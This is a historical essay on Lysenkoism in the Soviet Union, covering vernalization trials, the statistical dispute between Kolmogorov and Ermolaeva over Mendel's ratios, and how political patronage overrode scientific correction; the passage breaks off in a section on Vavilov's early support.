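# Lysenkoism and the capture of scientific correction in the Soviet Union

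## Soviet crop science and its checks before Lysenko

Lysenkoism was the doctrine of the Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko and the political campaign that imposed it on Soviet biology and farming between the early 1930s and 1965. Lysenko rejected genetics, the science of heredity based on genes and chromosomes. He held that growers could alter a crop's heredity by changing its growing conditions, and he promoted a series of farming methods that he said would raise yields quickly. Most of them failed when agronomists tested them properly, but Joseph Stalin and then Nikita Khrushchev backed him. His opponents lost their posts, and some lost their lives. In August 1948 the Soviet state banned genetics.

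The Soviet Union had many scientists who could spot the mistake. In the 1920s, leading American geneticists came to work in the USSR, and Soviet researchers worked in the United States and Germany (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019, *Lysenkoism Against Genetics*). The government funded these exchanges generously because it expected them to help agriculture. William Bateson, the English biologist who did most to spread Mendel's laws, visited in 1925 and concluded that Russia's rulers regarded science as "the best of all propaganda".

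### Collectivisation and the famine

Russia had a long record of failed harvests, and several more failed in the 1920s. The towns and the army depended on grain that millions of small peasant farms sold to the state. In the winter of 1927–28 the peasants sold much less of it, largely because the state paid badly and the shops had little for them to buy. Stalin first had officials seize grain. Then, from late 1929, he collectivised farming. Officials forced peasants to give up their land, animals and tools to collective farms, which worked to a state plan and owed the state a fixed delivery of grain. The police deported or imprisoned peasants they classed as rich, and many households slaughtered their livestock rather than hand it over.

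The state kept collecting grain as harvests fell. The famine of 1932–33 hit Ukraine, Kazakhstan, the northern Caucasus and the Volga region hardest, and Borinskaya and colleagues put the death toll at about six million. Historians still disagree about how much of the shortage came from drought and crop disease and how much from government policy.

Breeding a new crop variety takes years of crossing and selection. Geneticists promised results in four or five years, while Lysenko promised them in two or three. Officials with delivery quotas to meet had a strong reason to prefer the shorter timeline and little means of judging whether anyone could meet it.

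### Who tested a farming claim

Experimental farming in Russia began before the Soviet state. *Development, results and prospects of the spring durum wheat breeding in Russia* reports about 400 experimental institutions in 1917, 44 of them full experiment stations. The Soviet government added many more, and the official number of stations had reached 1,300 by 1932. Harper (2017), in *Human genetics in troubled times and places*, writes that Bateson in 1925 found Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant scientist, in charge of 400 stations with around 20,000 workers. That seems too many for Vavilov's own institute in 1925, and the figure probably fits the wider network of a few years later.

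Vavilov came from a Moscow merchant family and trained as an agronomist. According to *The Impact of Vavilov's Concept of the Centres of Crop Origin* (Loskutov, Ebert and Diederichsen, 2023), he then worked under Bateson in England, where he studied how cereals inherit resistance to fungal disease. He is best known for his work on where crops originated and where their variety is greatest, which showed breeders where to look for traits their own plants lacked. He died in prison in early 1943, less than three years after his arrest.

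Vavilov's base was the All-Union Institute of Plant Industry (VIR) in Leningrad, which began in 1894 as a small Bureau of Applied Botany. Its seed collection held 301 samples in 1901, according to Dzyubenko (2018) in *Vavilov's Collection of Worldwide Crop Genetic Resources in the 21st Century*. Vavilov travelled to some fifty countries to enlarge it, and by 1940 he and his staff had gathered more than 250,000 samples of crops and their wild relatives.

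The collection was raw material for breeding. *VIR*, a history of the institute, describes how Vavilov set up stations across the USSR so that researchers could study the same material in different conditions. They looked for plants that withstood drought, frost or rust, a fungal disease that ruins wheat. A breeder could then cross such a plant with a good local variety and select among successive generations until the wanted combination bred true. Dzyubenko notes that biographers divide Vavilov's programme at 1929, because he mainly collected plants before that year and mainly worked out the theory of breeding after it. So the state began to demand fast results just as the programme was turning from gathering seed to the slow work of using it.

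The government founded the Lenin All-Union Academy of Agricultural Sciences (VASKhNIL) in 1929, with Vavilov as its first president. The academy directed about 35 research institutes, and its meetings were where scientists argued out disputes in front of officials.

A new variety also had to pass a state trial before it reached farms. Vergunov (2021), in *В.В. Таланов*, credits the breeder V. V. Talanov with founding the trial system. Gossortkomissiya's *Размещение и специализация государственных сортоиспытательных станций* (2014), a directory from Russia's present-day variety commission, records 23 plots and five grain crops in 1924. Vavilov's institute took over the network in 1926, and by 1931, according to the directory, it had 168 general plots, 20 for rice and 15 for vegetables.

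In a variety trial, staff sow the candidate beside a standard, usually the variety that local farmers already grow, on the same soil and with the same care. They repeat the plots, because one strip of field may be better than the next, and then compare the harvests. *Научно-организационные основы отечественного сортоиспытания в 30-е годы XX ст* (Vasyliuk, 2013), a history of the trials in the 1930s, reports that from 1939, on plots with many candidates, testers sowed a strip of the standard after every two, so that each candidate grew next to it. Testers also deliberately infected some plots with common diseases, and a laboratory milled the grain and baked bread from it.

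In the autumn of 1930 the control bodies of Party and state confirmed that VIR should run this network for the whole country. They also gave the institute scientific direction of breeding and seed production, and a share in planning which varieties to replace and with what. In 1932 the agriculture commissariat (later called the ministry) merged VIR's network with the Ukrainian one. A second tier of 326 regional plots checked varieties under ordinary farm conditions. The people who ran the main trials therefore worked for a research institute rather than directly for the officials who set the sowing plans.

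That step disappeared in 1937, when the government created a State Commission for grain variety trials inside the commissariat. The commission was to have 1,055 plots, and by September it had taken over VIR's. Vasyliuk treats the change as progress, and in some ways it was. The network grew, and most of the new plots were on collective farms, where VIR had placed only 12 per cent of its plots, so the results better reflected the conditions in which the varieties would be grown. But the same commissariat now ran both the tests and the sowing campaigns.

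The trials tested varieties, and no reorganisation extended them to treatments that farmers apply to seed of any variety. The government could therefore order farmers to use a treatment that had not gone through the trials.

### What geneticists knew about heredity

Gregor Mendel, a monk in Moravia, had worked out the basic rules of inheritance in the 1860s by crossing peas. If a tall pea of a pure strain is crossed with a short one, all the offspring are tall. If those offspring fertilise themselves, about a quarter of the next generation is short. Whatever caused the shortness had passed through the tall generation intact instead of blending away.

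Biologists took up Mendel's work only in 1900. Thomas Hunt Morgan and his colleagues in the United States then used fruit flies to show that genes, as the factors of heredity were by then called, sit in a definite order on the chromosomes, thread-like bodies in the cell nucleus. In the mid-1920s Hermann Muller, a former student of Morgan's, found that X-rays cause random changes in genes, unrelated to what the fly needs.

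A plant breeder can only work with useful traits that are present in one of the parents or that arise by rare accident. Feeding a plant well makes it bigger but does not improve the genes in its seed. This is why Soviet breeders went on expeditions, collected a quarter of a million samples and spent years crossing plants.

The rival idea was the inheritance of acquired characteristics, the idea that changes an organism undergoes in its lifetime pass to its offspring. People usually link it with the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, though Darwin also gave it some room. Around 1930 it still had respectable supporters, above all in France and Germany. They had some reason for their view, since nobody knew what a gene was made of, and the mutations seen in laboratory flies were mostly defects, such as shrivelled wings. It was hard to see how evolution could build a well-adapted animal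 out of these. But they lacked an experiment that held up. The Austrian biologist Paul Kammerer had claimed several, but in 1926 an examiner found ink under the skin of his most important specimen, a toad.

Lysenko made his name with vernalization, which is moistening and chilling the seed of winter wheat so that it will flower after a spring sowing. Winter wheat needs a spell of cold before it will flower, so farmers usually sow it in autumn. Botanists knew that the treatment worked long before Lysenko, but he believed that it also changed the plant's heredity. Geneticists answered that the treated plant still had the genes of a winter wheat, so its offspring would need cold too. If a few descendants flowered without it, the original seed had probably been a mixture, and the spring sowing had selected the spring types. Anyone could settle the question by starting from a pure line and growing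 untreated plants for comparison.

A breeder's mistaken theory of heredity need not ruin harvests as long as someone measures the yields and acts on the results.

### Lysenko and his allies

Lysenko, born in 1898 to a Ukrainian peasant family, took a degree in agronomy at Kiev in 1925. He began his work on cold and plant development at an Azerbaijan station of Vavilov's institute. His supervisor there was a specialist in agricultural statistics, a subject Lysenko later said had no use in biology. In 1929 he moved to a new breeding institute in Odessa, with the support of the Ukrainian agriculture commissar.

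Isaak Prezent, who headed a society of Marxist biologists, joined Lysenko in 1932 and supplied the philosophy. Borinskaya and colleagues call him the main ideologist of a doctrine that denied that genes exist and taught that breeders could "retrain" plants.

Ivan Michurin, a fruit breeder whom the Soviet press had made famous, crossed distantly related plants to get hardier trees and berries. After Michurin died in 1935, Lysenko named his own doctrine "Michurinist biology", although Borinskaya and colleagues judge that Michurin's main ideas had nothing in common with it.

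### Finding, reporting and acting on an error

In this report, correction requires three steps: someone finds an error, someone reports it, and someone with authority acts on the report.

In 1930, specialists at experiment stations, on variety plots and in the laboratories of VIR and its sister institutes were responsible for finding and reporting errors. They had ample opportunity to report them in scientific journals, in the farming press and at meetings of VASKhNIL. More than 2,000 people had attended the national congress of geneticists and breeders in Leningrad in January 1929, and the country's leaders had sent telegrams of welcome. VIR had some say in what was done about varieties, since it helped draw up the plans for replacing them. The agriculture commissariats and, above them, the Party leadership decided what to do about everything else.

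On 11 November 1929 the *Agricultural Paper* printed the opinions of two breeders, a geneticist and a plant physiologist, all senior specialists, on vernalization. They thought the technique promising but advised thorough testing before farms adopted it widely. Nobody punished them for this advice, but the authorities ignored it and ordered immediate use in 1931, two years before the famine reached its worst. Specialists could still identify problems and report them publicly at that point, but they had no power to make officials wait.

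Their own position was also weaker than it looked. Vavilov was president of VASKhNIL, director of VIR and soon head of the Academy of Sciences' genetics institute. He also sat on the Central Executive Committee, formally the highest organ of the Soviet state. On 2 February 1930 he wrote cheerfully to the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky in America that "the need for geneticists is great". But all of this depended on government favour. The state paid for every station and could fill every post, and because Vavilov held so many posts, it could remove the leadership of several institutions by turning against him alone. In *Советское научное растениеводство*, an article on Soviet crop science, Vavilov (1935) described science as one of the foundations of socialist construction and credited the wide network of institutes with making the state's great farming measures possible in the shortest time.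 A scientist who justified his institutes this way would find it hard to tell the state that a measure was wrong.

A patron is a political leader whose support decides who gets posts, money and safety. A body that tests scientific claims is captured when the people making those claims, or their patrons, control it. Soviet crop science was not yet captured in 1930, since its trials were competent and its experts disagreed with officials in print. But no part of it was protected from control by patrons.

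Borinskaya and colleagues give most of the following dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1929 | The government founds VASKhNIL, with Vavilov as president |
| November 1929 | Four specialists advise thorough testing of vernalization before wide use |
| 1931 | The authorities order its immediate use on farms |
| 1932–33 | Famine kills about six million people |
| 1935 | Vavilov loses the presidency of VASKhNIL; Lysenko names his doctrine after Michurin |
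| 1937 | The agriculture commissariat takes the grain variety trials away from VIR |
| 1938 | Lysenko becomes president of VASKhNIL |
| August 1940 | The secret police arrest Vavilov, who dies in prison in 1943 |
| August 1948 | A VASKhNIL session makes Lysenko's doctrine official and ends open work in genetics |
| March 1953 | Stalin dies; Khrushchev rises to power and later backs Lysenko |
| 1955–56 | More than 300 scientists sign a letter against Lysenko, who then loses the VASKhNIL presidency |
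| October 1964 | The Central Committee, the Party's leading body, removes Khrushchev |
| 1965 | Lysenko loses the directorship of the Institute of Genetics |

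## How failed field trials stopped counting

Winter wheat usually yields more than spring wheat because it has a longer season, but in parts of Ukraine hard frosts often killed it. Lysenko proposed that farms avoid these losses through vernalization, which meant holding back winter seed, treating it and sowing it in spring. According to Borinskaya and colleagues, he promised much larger yields from varieties that a harsh winter would otherwise destroy. He called the treatment *yarovizatsiya*, from the Russian word for spring cereals. *Lysenko and the Screwworm Fly* traces "vernalization" to the Latin for "of the spring".

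Lysenko made three claims about vernalization, and the truth of the first made the other two more credible for years. He said that chilled winter wheat would flower in its first summer, which was true. He said that farms using the treatment would harvest more grain, which anyone could check by weighing the harvest. He also said that the treatment changed the plant's heredity, which geneticists already knew to be false.

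### What cold does to wheat

Zhivotovsky's *Неизвестный Лысенко* ("The Unknown Lysenko", 2014) makes the fullest case for Lysenko as a plant physiologist. Zhivotovsky admires Lysenko and wants to restore his reputation, so the book's judgements call for some caution, but its account of the early experiments is clear.

At the Azerbaijan station Lysenko wanted to grow peas and vetch over the mild winter, because in summer all the irrigation water went to cotton. He sowed many varieties late in the autumn. The first pea to ripen in spring was Victoria, which nobody regarded as an early variety. Lysenko concluded that Victoria needs a long cold spell before it can develop further, and that it then develops faster than other peas. It grew slowly when sown in spring because it had not yet had enough cold. An autumn sowing gave every variety the cold it needed, so Victoria ripened first.

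Lysenko began testing wheat and other cereals while still in Azerbaijan. After moving to Odessa, he tested many more wheat varieties, in places as different as Kazakhstan, the northern Caucasus and the Khibiny mountains in the far north. Some botanists had thought that winter wheat needs a period of rest, and others that the ripe grain has to freeze. The German botanist Gustav Gassner had concluded in 1918 that the plant needs cold early in its life. Zhivotovsky credits Lysenko with showing that the cold can begin to act as soon as the grain starts to germinate, at temperatures just above freezing. This mattered in practice because farmers could chill damp grain in a shed before sowing it.

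Lysenko built a theory of plant development on these results. It held that a plant passes through stages in a fixed order and cannot enter the next stage until it has had the conditions the current one requires. One stage depended on temperature and a later one on light. He also distinguished growth, in which a plant adds mass, from development, in which it moves towards flowering. A wheat plant, for example, can put out leaves for months without coming closer to making grain.

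Others had studied the treatment before Lysenko. Borinskaya and colleagues list Gassner, as well as John Klippart in the United States and Efim Grachev in Russia, who both worked on it in the nineteenth century. None of them saw it raise yields. Nikolai and Boris Demchinskii had also promoted a similar technique in Russia as a cure for food shortages. *Lysenkoism as a Global Phenomenon*, a collection of historical essays, opens with a chapter on why their remedy was rejected and Lysenko's accepted, which uses the comparison to examine the scientific community's role.

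Foreign scientists took Lysenko's work seriously. Vavilov told the international genetics congress in the United States in 1932 that it was a remarkable discovery with great possibilities for breeders. A breeder who can change when a plant flowers can cross varieties that would otherwise flower weeks apart, and Vavilov had a huge collection of such varieties. Zhivotovsky also points to a 1948 American volume on vernalization, which printed Lysenko's portrait among those of eight leading contributors. The British specialist R. O. Whyte wrote in it that Gassner was a forerunner, but credited Lysenko's method with reviving interest in the subject.

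All this praise concerns when a plant flowers. A plant that flowers earlier does not necessarily yield more grain, and it may yield less if it has had less time to grow. The praise also has no bearing on heredity, for which the relevant test was the pure-line test that geneticists proposed.

### The treatment on the farm

The procedure was simple on paper. Farm workers spread the seed on the floor of a shed and wetted it with a measured amount of water, enough to start germination but too little for the sprouts to grow out. They then kept winter wheat near freezing for a month or more, while spring wheat needed a shorter and milder cold treatment. Damp grain heats up and goes mouldy, so they had to keep turning it with shovels and checking its temperature. When the fields were ready, they had to sow it quickly, before it sprouted or rotted.

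A research station with a cold room could vernalize a few kilograms of seed. A collective farm in the early 1930s had to treat tonnes of it in whatever barns it had, often without a reliable thermometer, and in the weeks when it most needed its workers elsewhere. If the thaw came late, the seed was ready before the fields could be sown. Borinskaya and colleagues write that by 1935 the treatment had proved to take too much labor to be practical, and that it was sometimes harmful because treated seed germinated less well.

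The campaign also spread from winter wheat to spring varieties, where there was less physiological reason to expect a large benefit. Zhivotovsky himself notes that the seedlings of some spring crops respond to cold, but that they need far less of it and an early spring sowing provides all they need. The treatment therefore added little on a farm that sowed on time. It could perhaps bring the harvest forward by a few days, which might save a crop where drought or frost comes early but make no difference elsewhere. To find out where it helped, agronomists would have had to test it in many regions over several seasons.

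Four specialists said as much when vernalization first came to public attention. In 1929 Lysenko's father, a peasant farmer, sowed about half a hectare with treated winter wheat. It ripened, and Lysenko's supporters reported an excellent yield. Aleksandr Shlikhter, the Ukrainian agriculture commissar, began to promote vernalization as a wonder technique. But half a hectare in one summer could show only that treated winter wheat would ripen after a spring sowing, not how much the treatment had added to the yield. There was no untreated crop of another suitable variety beside it for comparison, and one field in a good year can exceed the average without treatment.

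Four scientists replied in the *Agricultural Paper* that November. Petr Lisitsyn, Nikolai Tulaikov and Andrei Sapegin were crop breeders, and Sapegin was also a geneticist. The fourth, the physiologist Nikolai Maksimov, worked on the same questions as Lysenko and knew the effect was real. Borinskaya and colleagues think pressure from the authorities shaped what the four wrote, which may explain why they called the technique promising before they asked for comprehensive testing. A hurried reader could take the article as an endorsement. The 1931 order came less than two years later, too soon for anyone to have gathered several seasons of results.

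The order also made a poor test result a criticism of government policy, when earlier it would have been a reason to wait. Most of the evidence now came from farms that had instructions to carry out that policy.

### How Lysenko collected his evidence

Lysenko's institute gathered much of its evidence by sending questionnaires to collective farms. Farm staff recorded how much land they had sown with treated seed and what it had yielded, and Lysenko's side published the gains. The number of farms looked impressive beside the few plots of an experiment station. *TD Lysenko*, a teaching page from Memorial University, reports that he claimed an increase of as much as 15 per cent for wheat without controlled experiments, although earlier data had shown only marginal gains.

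In a controlled experiment, treated and untreated seed would have had the same soil and care, as competing varieties did in the state trials. The questionnaires could not ensure this. A farm chairman with orders to vernalize might well put the treated seed on his best field and give it his most careful workers. If that field yielded more than the one next to it, better soil or weeding could account for the whole difference. The staff also knew which field was supposed to yield more, and they estimated many yields by eye or from a small sample.

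If farms with bad results were less likely to return the questionnaires, the responses would have overstated the average result even if every farm had measured honestly. This error can be large.

Suppose that vernalization has no effect. Each farm compares one treated field with one untreated field, and their yields differ by chance because no two fields are alike. If these differences are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 2 centners per hectare, about two thirds of the farms will find a difference of less than 2 centners per hectare in either direction. Half will find a gain and half a loss.

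Now suppose that only the farms with a gain report. The average of the positive half of such a curve is the standard deviation multiplied by √(2/π), or about 0.8. The mean reported gain is therefore

2 × √(2/π) ≈ 1.6 centners per hectare.

Borinskaya and colleagues put ordinary Soviet wheat yields in the 1940s at 7 to 8 centners per hectare. At those yields, an apparent gain of 1.6 centners from a treatment with no effect is an increase of about a fifth, more than Lysenko claimed.

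Collecting more questionnaires does not correct the average. With 5,000 returned forms, it would be precise to within a few hundredths of a centner but still wrong by 1.6 centners. The error shrinks only as more of the farms with losses reply. If all the farms with gains reply, and a fraction *r* of those with losses, the mean reported gain is 1.6 × (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*) centners.

| Share of losing farms that report | Mean reported gain (centners per hectare) |
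|---|---|
| None | 1.60 |
| Half | 0.53 |
| Nine in ten | 0.08 |
| All | 0 |

Soviet farms had good reason to withhold reports of failure, since a chairman who reported that an ordered measure had lowered his harvest invited questions about how he had carried it out. The arithmetic does not prove that farms did this, and nobody could tell from the returned forms whether they had.

### Konstantinov's trials

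Petr Konstantinov, a leading plant breeder, ran the trials that the four specialists had asked for. Over several years in the first half of the 1930s, he compared vernalized with untreated wheat at many stations. Later writers quote an average gain from these trials of about 4 kilograms (0.04 centners) per hectare.

That is an increase of about half of one per cent on a yield of 7 or 8 centners. If the differences between paired plots scatter as widely as in the illustration, the average of even 400 comparisons has a standard error of about 10 kilograms, so the true effect could easily have been zero or slightly negative.

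The gain would not have justified the treatment either. A hectare of wheat takes about 150 kilograms of seed. If the treatment spoils only 3 per cent of it, the farm loses more grain than it gains, even without counting the weeks of shovelling.

An average of this kind can't distinguish between vernalization having no effect anywhere and its helping in a few dry regions while doing harm in others, with the two cancelling out. A defender of Lysenko could fairly have asked for the yields region by region. But if yields had improved in some regions, the sensible policy would have been to vernalize only there, and the government was ordering it across the country.

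In 1936 Konstantinov published his criticism and the test results in a Soviet agricultural journal, together with Lisitsyn, one of the four specialists of 1929, and Doncho Kostov, a Bulgarian geneticist then working in the USSR. Lysenko responded with a warning rather than better trials. He told Konstantinov that when science swept away mistaken data, it also swept away the people who insisted on them, which was a threat at that time. He blamed his failures on enemies, an explanation that Borinskaya and colleagues say appealed to Stalin.

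The area under vernalized crops went on growing. Huxley's *Revelations in science*, a popular article, gives these figures:

| Year | Area sown with vernalized seed (million hectares) |
|---|---|
| 1935 | 2.1 |
| 1937 | 8.9 |
| 1940 | 14 |

The reported area of vernalized crops rose more than fourfold in the two years after 1935, which makes it unlikely that the Soviet Union gave up vernalization in the mid-1930s. The method had failed as agronomy by then, but the campaign was still far from its full size. The figures are somewhat suspect, since farms had targets to meet and could report hectares they had never treated, or had treated only by wetting the seed the night before. Even so, they show what the authorities wanted to hear.

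The state trial network tested only crop varieties, so it could not stop the spread of vernalization, Lysenko's seed treatment. Konstantinov could publish his trial results, but no official had to read them before issuing the next sowing plan.

### Lysenko and statistics

Konstantinov's argument depends on using statistics to judge whether a small average difference is more than chance. Lysenko rejected that question, although he had worked under a statistician in Azerbaijan. His first substantial study, on temperature and the timing of plant development, was full of calculations, which Maksimov criticised. Afterwards Lysenko maintained that mathematics had no place in biology.

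Lysenko could interpret chance variation however he liked. He counted treated fields that happened to do well as successes for vernalization. His supporters, arguing against Mendel's laws, treated ordinary random variation as proof that no such laws existed.

In 1939 N. I. Ermolaeva published an experiment of this second kind in *Yarovizatsiya*, a journal named after Lysenko's technique. *A.N. Kolmogorov's defence of Mendelism* (Stark and Seneta, 2011) reprints her counts and goes through the dispute that followed. Ermolaeva repeated part of Mendel's work with peas. She crossed pure strains, let the hybrid plants fertilise themselves, and sorted each plant's offspring by colour. In one set of families she looked at the seed coat (greyish-brown or white), and in another at the cotyledons, the seed leaves inside the pea (yellow or green). Greyish-brown and yellow are dominant, so Mendel's rule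 predicts that three quarters of the offspring will show them.

Taken together, the peas in Ermolaeva's family-by-family data came close to Mendel's 3:1 ratio, with 73.6 per cent having the dominant seed coat and 73.9 per cent the dominant cotyledon colour. But individual families varied a good deal, and she concluded that there was no constant ratio.

Under Mendel's rule, each seed has a three-in-four chance of showing the dominant colour, independently of the others, so not every family will split exactly three to one. A family of 20 will often contain 13 or 17 such seeds instead of 15, just as 20 coin tosses will often give 8 heads or 12. The question is whether the families varied more than chance allows.

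### Kolmogorov's answer

The geneticist Aleksandr Serebrovsky showed Ermolaeva's article to Andrei Kolmogorov, a founder of modern probability theory. Kolmogorov replied in 1940 in the *Doklady*, the proceedings of the Academy of Sciences.

He began by putting families of different sizes on a common scale. Take a family of *n* plants, of which *m* show the dominant colour. The observed share is *m*/*n* and the expected share is 3/4. If Mendel is right, the standard deviation of the observed share is the square root of (3/4 × 1/4)/*n*, which is √(3/(16*n*)). Dividing the gap by this amount gives the normalised deviation:

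Δ = (*m*/*n* − 3/4) / √(3/(16*n*))

For reasonably large families, Δ should follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first three families in Ermolaeva's seed-coat data each had 20 members, which split 17 to 3, 16 to 4 and 15 to 5. Their values of Δ are about 1.03, 0.52 and 0. Even the 17-to-3 split is quite an ordinary departure from three to one for 20 seeds.

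In a standard normal distribution about 68 per cent of values lie between −1 and 1. Kolmogorov counted how many families did:

| | Seed-coat colour | Cotyledon colour | Expected if Mendel is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of families | 98 | 123 | |
| Deviation of 1 or less | 67% | 69% | 68% |
| Deviation greater than 1 | 33% | 31% | 32% |

Ermolaeva had taken the large number of families with deviations above 1 as evidence against Mendel. Kolmogorov found this strange, because Mendel's theory predicts deviations that large in nearly a third of families. By her standard, the theory could have passed only if the peas had varied less than expected by chance.

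He then used a stricter test that he had published in 1933, now called the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. It compares the whole set of deviations with the bell curve. For every value *x*, it measures the gap between the proportion of families with a deviation of *x* or less and the proportion that the curve predicts. The test statistic is the largest gap multiplied by the square root of the number of families. A large value means that the data fit the theory badly.

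Kolmogorov got 0.75 for cotyledon colour and 0.82 for the seed coat. Stark and Seneta's account also gives figures of 0.37 and 0.49, which correspond to the probability of a smaller gap. So if Mendel was right, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur about 63 per cent of the time for cotyledons and 51 per cent for seed coats. The fit was good, and Kolmogorov called Ermolaeva's material "a new brilliant confirmation of Mendel's laws".

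### The replies by Lysenko and Kolman

Lysenko answered in the same journal later in 1940. He repeated Ermolaeva's conclusion that it made no sense to look for a single three-to-one ratio behind such variable results. He did not address Kolmogorov's point that the results varied as much as one would expect if a single ratio held.

A second reply came from Ernst Kolman, a Party philosopher who wrote on mathematics. Stark and Seneta describe him as a leading figure in attacks on Soviet mathematicians. In the early 1930s he had run the natural science association of the Communist Academy, where he claimed that Soviet biology was full of saboteurs. Only members of the Academy of Sciences could publish in the *Doklady* or submit other people's work, so Lysenko submitted Kolman's note. Kolmogorov was on the journal's editorial committee, and the mathematician Sergei Bernstein was one of its editors.

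Kolman used the occasion to remind readers of Serebrovsky's past "errors" and said that Serebrovsky had more than once pretended to repent of them. But he also made two scientific points that deserve an answer.

He quoted a passage from Bernstein's own textbook saying that data compatible with Mendel's hypothesis do not prove it, since other theories might fit the same data. The logic is correct, but Ermolaeva had claimed that her data contradicted Mendel, and refuting her only required showing that they did not. The evidence for Mendel's laws came from forty years of crosses by researchers in many countries.

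Kolman also noticed that in the cotyledon data the observed curve lay fairly consistently to one side of the theoretical one, because there were slightly too few yellow peas. Stark and Seneta confirm this. But the shortfall across all the families is about 1.3 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a deviation at least that large, in either direction, nearly one time in five. The seed-coat data showed no such consistent shift.

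### Stark and Seneta's check

Kolmogorov's analysis had faults that neither of his opponents found. Stark and Seneta reran his test with modern software and got 1.00 instead of 0.75 for the cotyledons, and 0.66 instead of 0.82 for the seed coats. The corresponding probabilities are 27 and 78 per cent. Both results are still consistent with Mendel's laws, but Kolmogorov seems to have made mistakes in the calculation.

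His method also had a problem, because the test assumes a quantity that can take any value, while peas are counted in whole numbers and several families had identical results. The bell curve is a poor approximation for small families, and half of the seed-coat families had fewer than 12 members, including one with only two.

Some of Ermolaeva's counts are hard to believe. One family had 17 recessive offspring and no dominant ones. If the parent was a hybrid, the chance of this is about one in 17 billion. Another family had 50 yellow peas and no green ones, which has a chance of less than one in a million. Most likely, a few of the parents were not hybrids. Her summary tables also disagree with her detailed ones in many places, and she marked families or groups as failing Mendel's rule when they were only about one standard error away from it.

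Stark and Seneta therefore tried again with the chi-squared test, which adds up the squared deviations. They kept only families with at least 20 members and dropped the one with 50 yellow peas. If Mendel's three-to-one ratio is right, a total at least as large as theirs would occur about 9 per cent of the time for seed coats and 11 per cent for cotyledons. Statisticians usually reject a hypothesis only when this figure is below 5 per cent, so the data give no strong reason to doubt the ratio. They also found no other constant ratio that fit meaningfully better.

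This is weaker support than Kolmogorov claimed. Only 13 of the 98 seed-coat families were big enough to use, and a test on so few would detect only large departures from the theory. Stark and Seneta also accept that the full data, including the odd families, vary more than a constant ratio allows, which they attribute at least partly to poor experimental control. They advise anyone who had only Ermolaeva's results to repeat the experiment and then try other crosses, as Mendel had done.

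That would have been a normal scientific exchange, and in early 1940 it may still have looked possible. Saito argues in *The Institute of Genetics from 1939 to 1940* that around April the geneticists at the Academy's institute still had more influence there than Lysenko's followers. The *Doklady* issue that listed Bernstein among its editors and carried Kolman's reply came out on 30 September, when Vavilov had already been in prison for more than a month.

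The dispute over peas later spread to statistics. At a national statistics conference in Tashkent in 1948, speakers condemned the economist and statistician Vasily Nemchinov for using statistics to defend genetics and for treating it as an arbiter over other sciences. Vsevolod Romanovsky, whose textbook Kolmogorov had relied on for his test, had to confess to ideological errors in his earlier work. O. B. Sheynin, a historian of statistics whom Stark and Seneta quote, reads the proceedings as a disguised attack on Kolmogorov. In 1950 Kolmogorov's close associate Boris Gnedenko, apparently to protect probability theory, publicly regretted that leading mathematicians had supported Mendelism. Bernstein, however, refused to cut a few pages on Mendel from the fifth edition of his probability textbook, and the book got no further than page proofs.

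## Why the Party leadership backed Lysenko

Konstantinov's results were in print by 1936, yet Soviet leaders supported Lysenko, with some wavering, until 1964. They did so largely because farming was in trouble for most of those years, and Lysenko gave them a quick remedy to announce and, when it failed, somebody to blame. In return, they gave him posts, publicity and protection.

### Promises and deadlines

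In August 1931 the Party and government issued a resolution on plant breeding. According to the biologist Medvedev's *Stalin och Lysenko* (2003), it gave the country two years to replace its low-yielding crops with high-yielding varieties. It also cut the time for producing a new variety from ten or twelve years to four or five. The new wheats had to be high-yielding, rich in protein and resistant to cold, drought and disease. Vavilov and most other geneticists thought these demands unreasonable. Borinskaya and colleagues write that the geneticists themselves promised new varieties in four to five years, so the geneticists may have accepted the state's deadline in public while doubting that they could meet it.

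The old figure of ten or twelve years followed from the way wheat breeds. If a breeder crosses two pure varieties, every plant in the first generation carries both parents' versions of any gene in which they differ. The plants then fertilise themselves, and the proportion carrying both versions of a given gene halves with each generation, falling to about 3 per cent after five rounds. At one generation a year, a breeder needs about six years from the cross to get lines that breed nearly true. Field trials take another three or four seasons, and growing enough seed for farms adds more time.

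Breeders can grow two or three generations a year in a greenhouse, and chilling winter wheat seed helps because the plants then don't need a natural winter. This might cut the first six years to two or three. But a greenhouse can't shorten the trials, since breeders have to grow a variety through a dry summer to learn how it copes with one.

Lysenko promised new crop varieties in two or three years, and productive new wheats and cottons in two and a half (Soyfer, 2001). Even with a greenhouse, he could meet that schedule only by skipping most of the testing.

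### Credit and blame

Officials rewarded Lysenko for his promises long before anyone could check them. After the famine of 1932–33, Iakov Iakovlev, the Soviet agriculture commissar, told Vavilov to fully support Lysenko's work and see to his needs. In 1934 Lysenko joined the Ukrainian Academy of Sciences and became director of the Odessa institute.

The historian Siegelbaum writes in *Lysenkoism in Biology* that the leaders also liked Lysenko's plain "proletarian" way of talking, which contrasted with the caution of academic scientists. A careful agronomist would have said that vernalization might help in some districts but needed several more seasons of trials, which was of little use to a commissar who had to meet a sowing plan.

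In February 1935 Lysenko spoke in the Kremlin to a congress of collective-farm shock workers, the official name for farmers who beat their targets. He said that saboteurs were at work in science as well as on the farms, and that a class enemy was still a class enemy even if he was a scientist. Stalin, who was in the hall, called out, "Bravo, Comrade Lysenko, bravo!"

By that year vernalization was in trouble on the farms, and blaming enemies was convenient for others besides Lysenko. It made the officials who had ordered the method's immediate use in 1931 victims of sabotage, rather than people who shared responsibility for a bad method. Medvedev writes that Lysenko and his friends blamed their broken promises on supporters of "bourgeois" genetics who would not cooperate. A geneticist who asked for more trials could now look like a saboteur.

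Lysenko kept making new promises. Soyfer lists several, including that growers could alter the heredity of potatoes and sugar beet by planting them at a different time, and that they could raise yields markedly by letting varieties cross-pollinate. Each proposal needed its own trials, which would take years, so his critics were always reporting on an earlier promise. Konstantinov had spent several seasons testing vernalization, and by the time he published, Lysenko was already offering new varieties as well.

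### Vavilov's early support

The politicians had some scientific encouragement. Vavilov praised vernalization abroad in 1932 and kept helping Lysenko at home for several years. In *A lesson from Lysenkoism?*, the Norwegian historian Roll-Hansen (2010) points out that Lysenko's methods featured prominently in a plant breeding treatise Vavilov edited in 1935, and that Vavilov still defended him vigorously in scientific debates that summer. A writer for the National Association of Scholars, an American group whose journal publishes opinion, also says Vavilov often defended Lysenko to colleagues.

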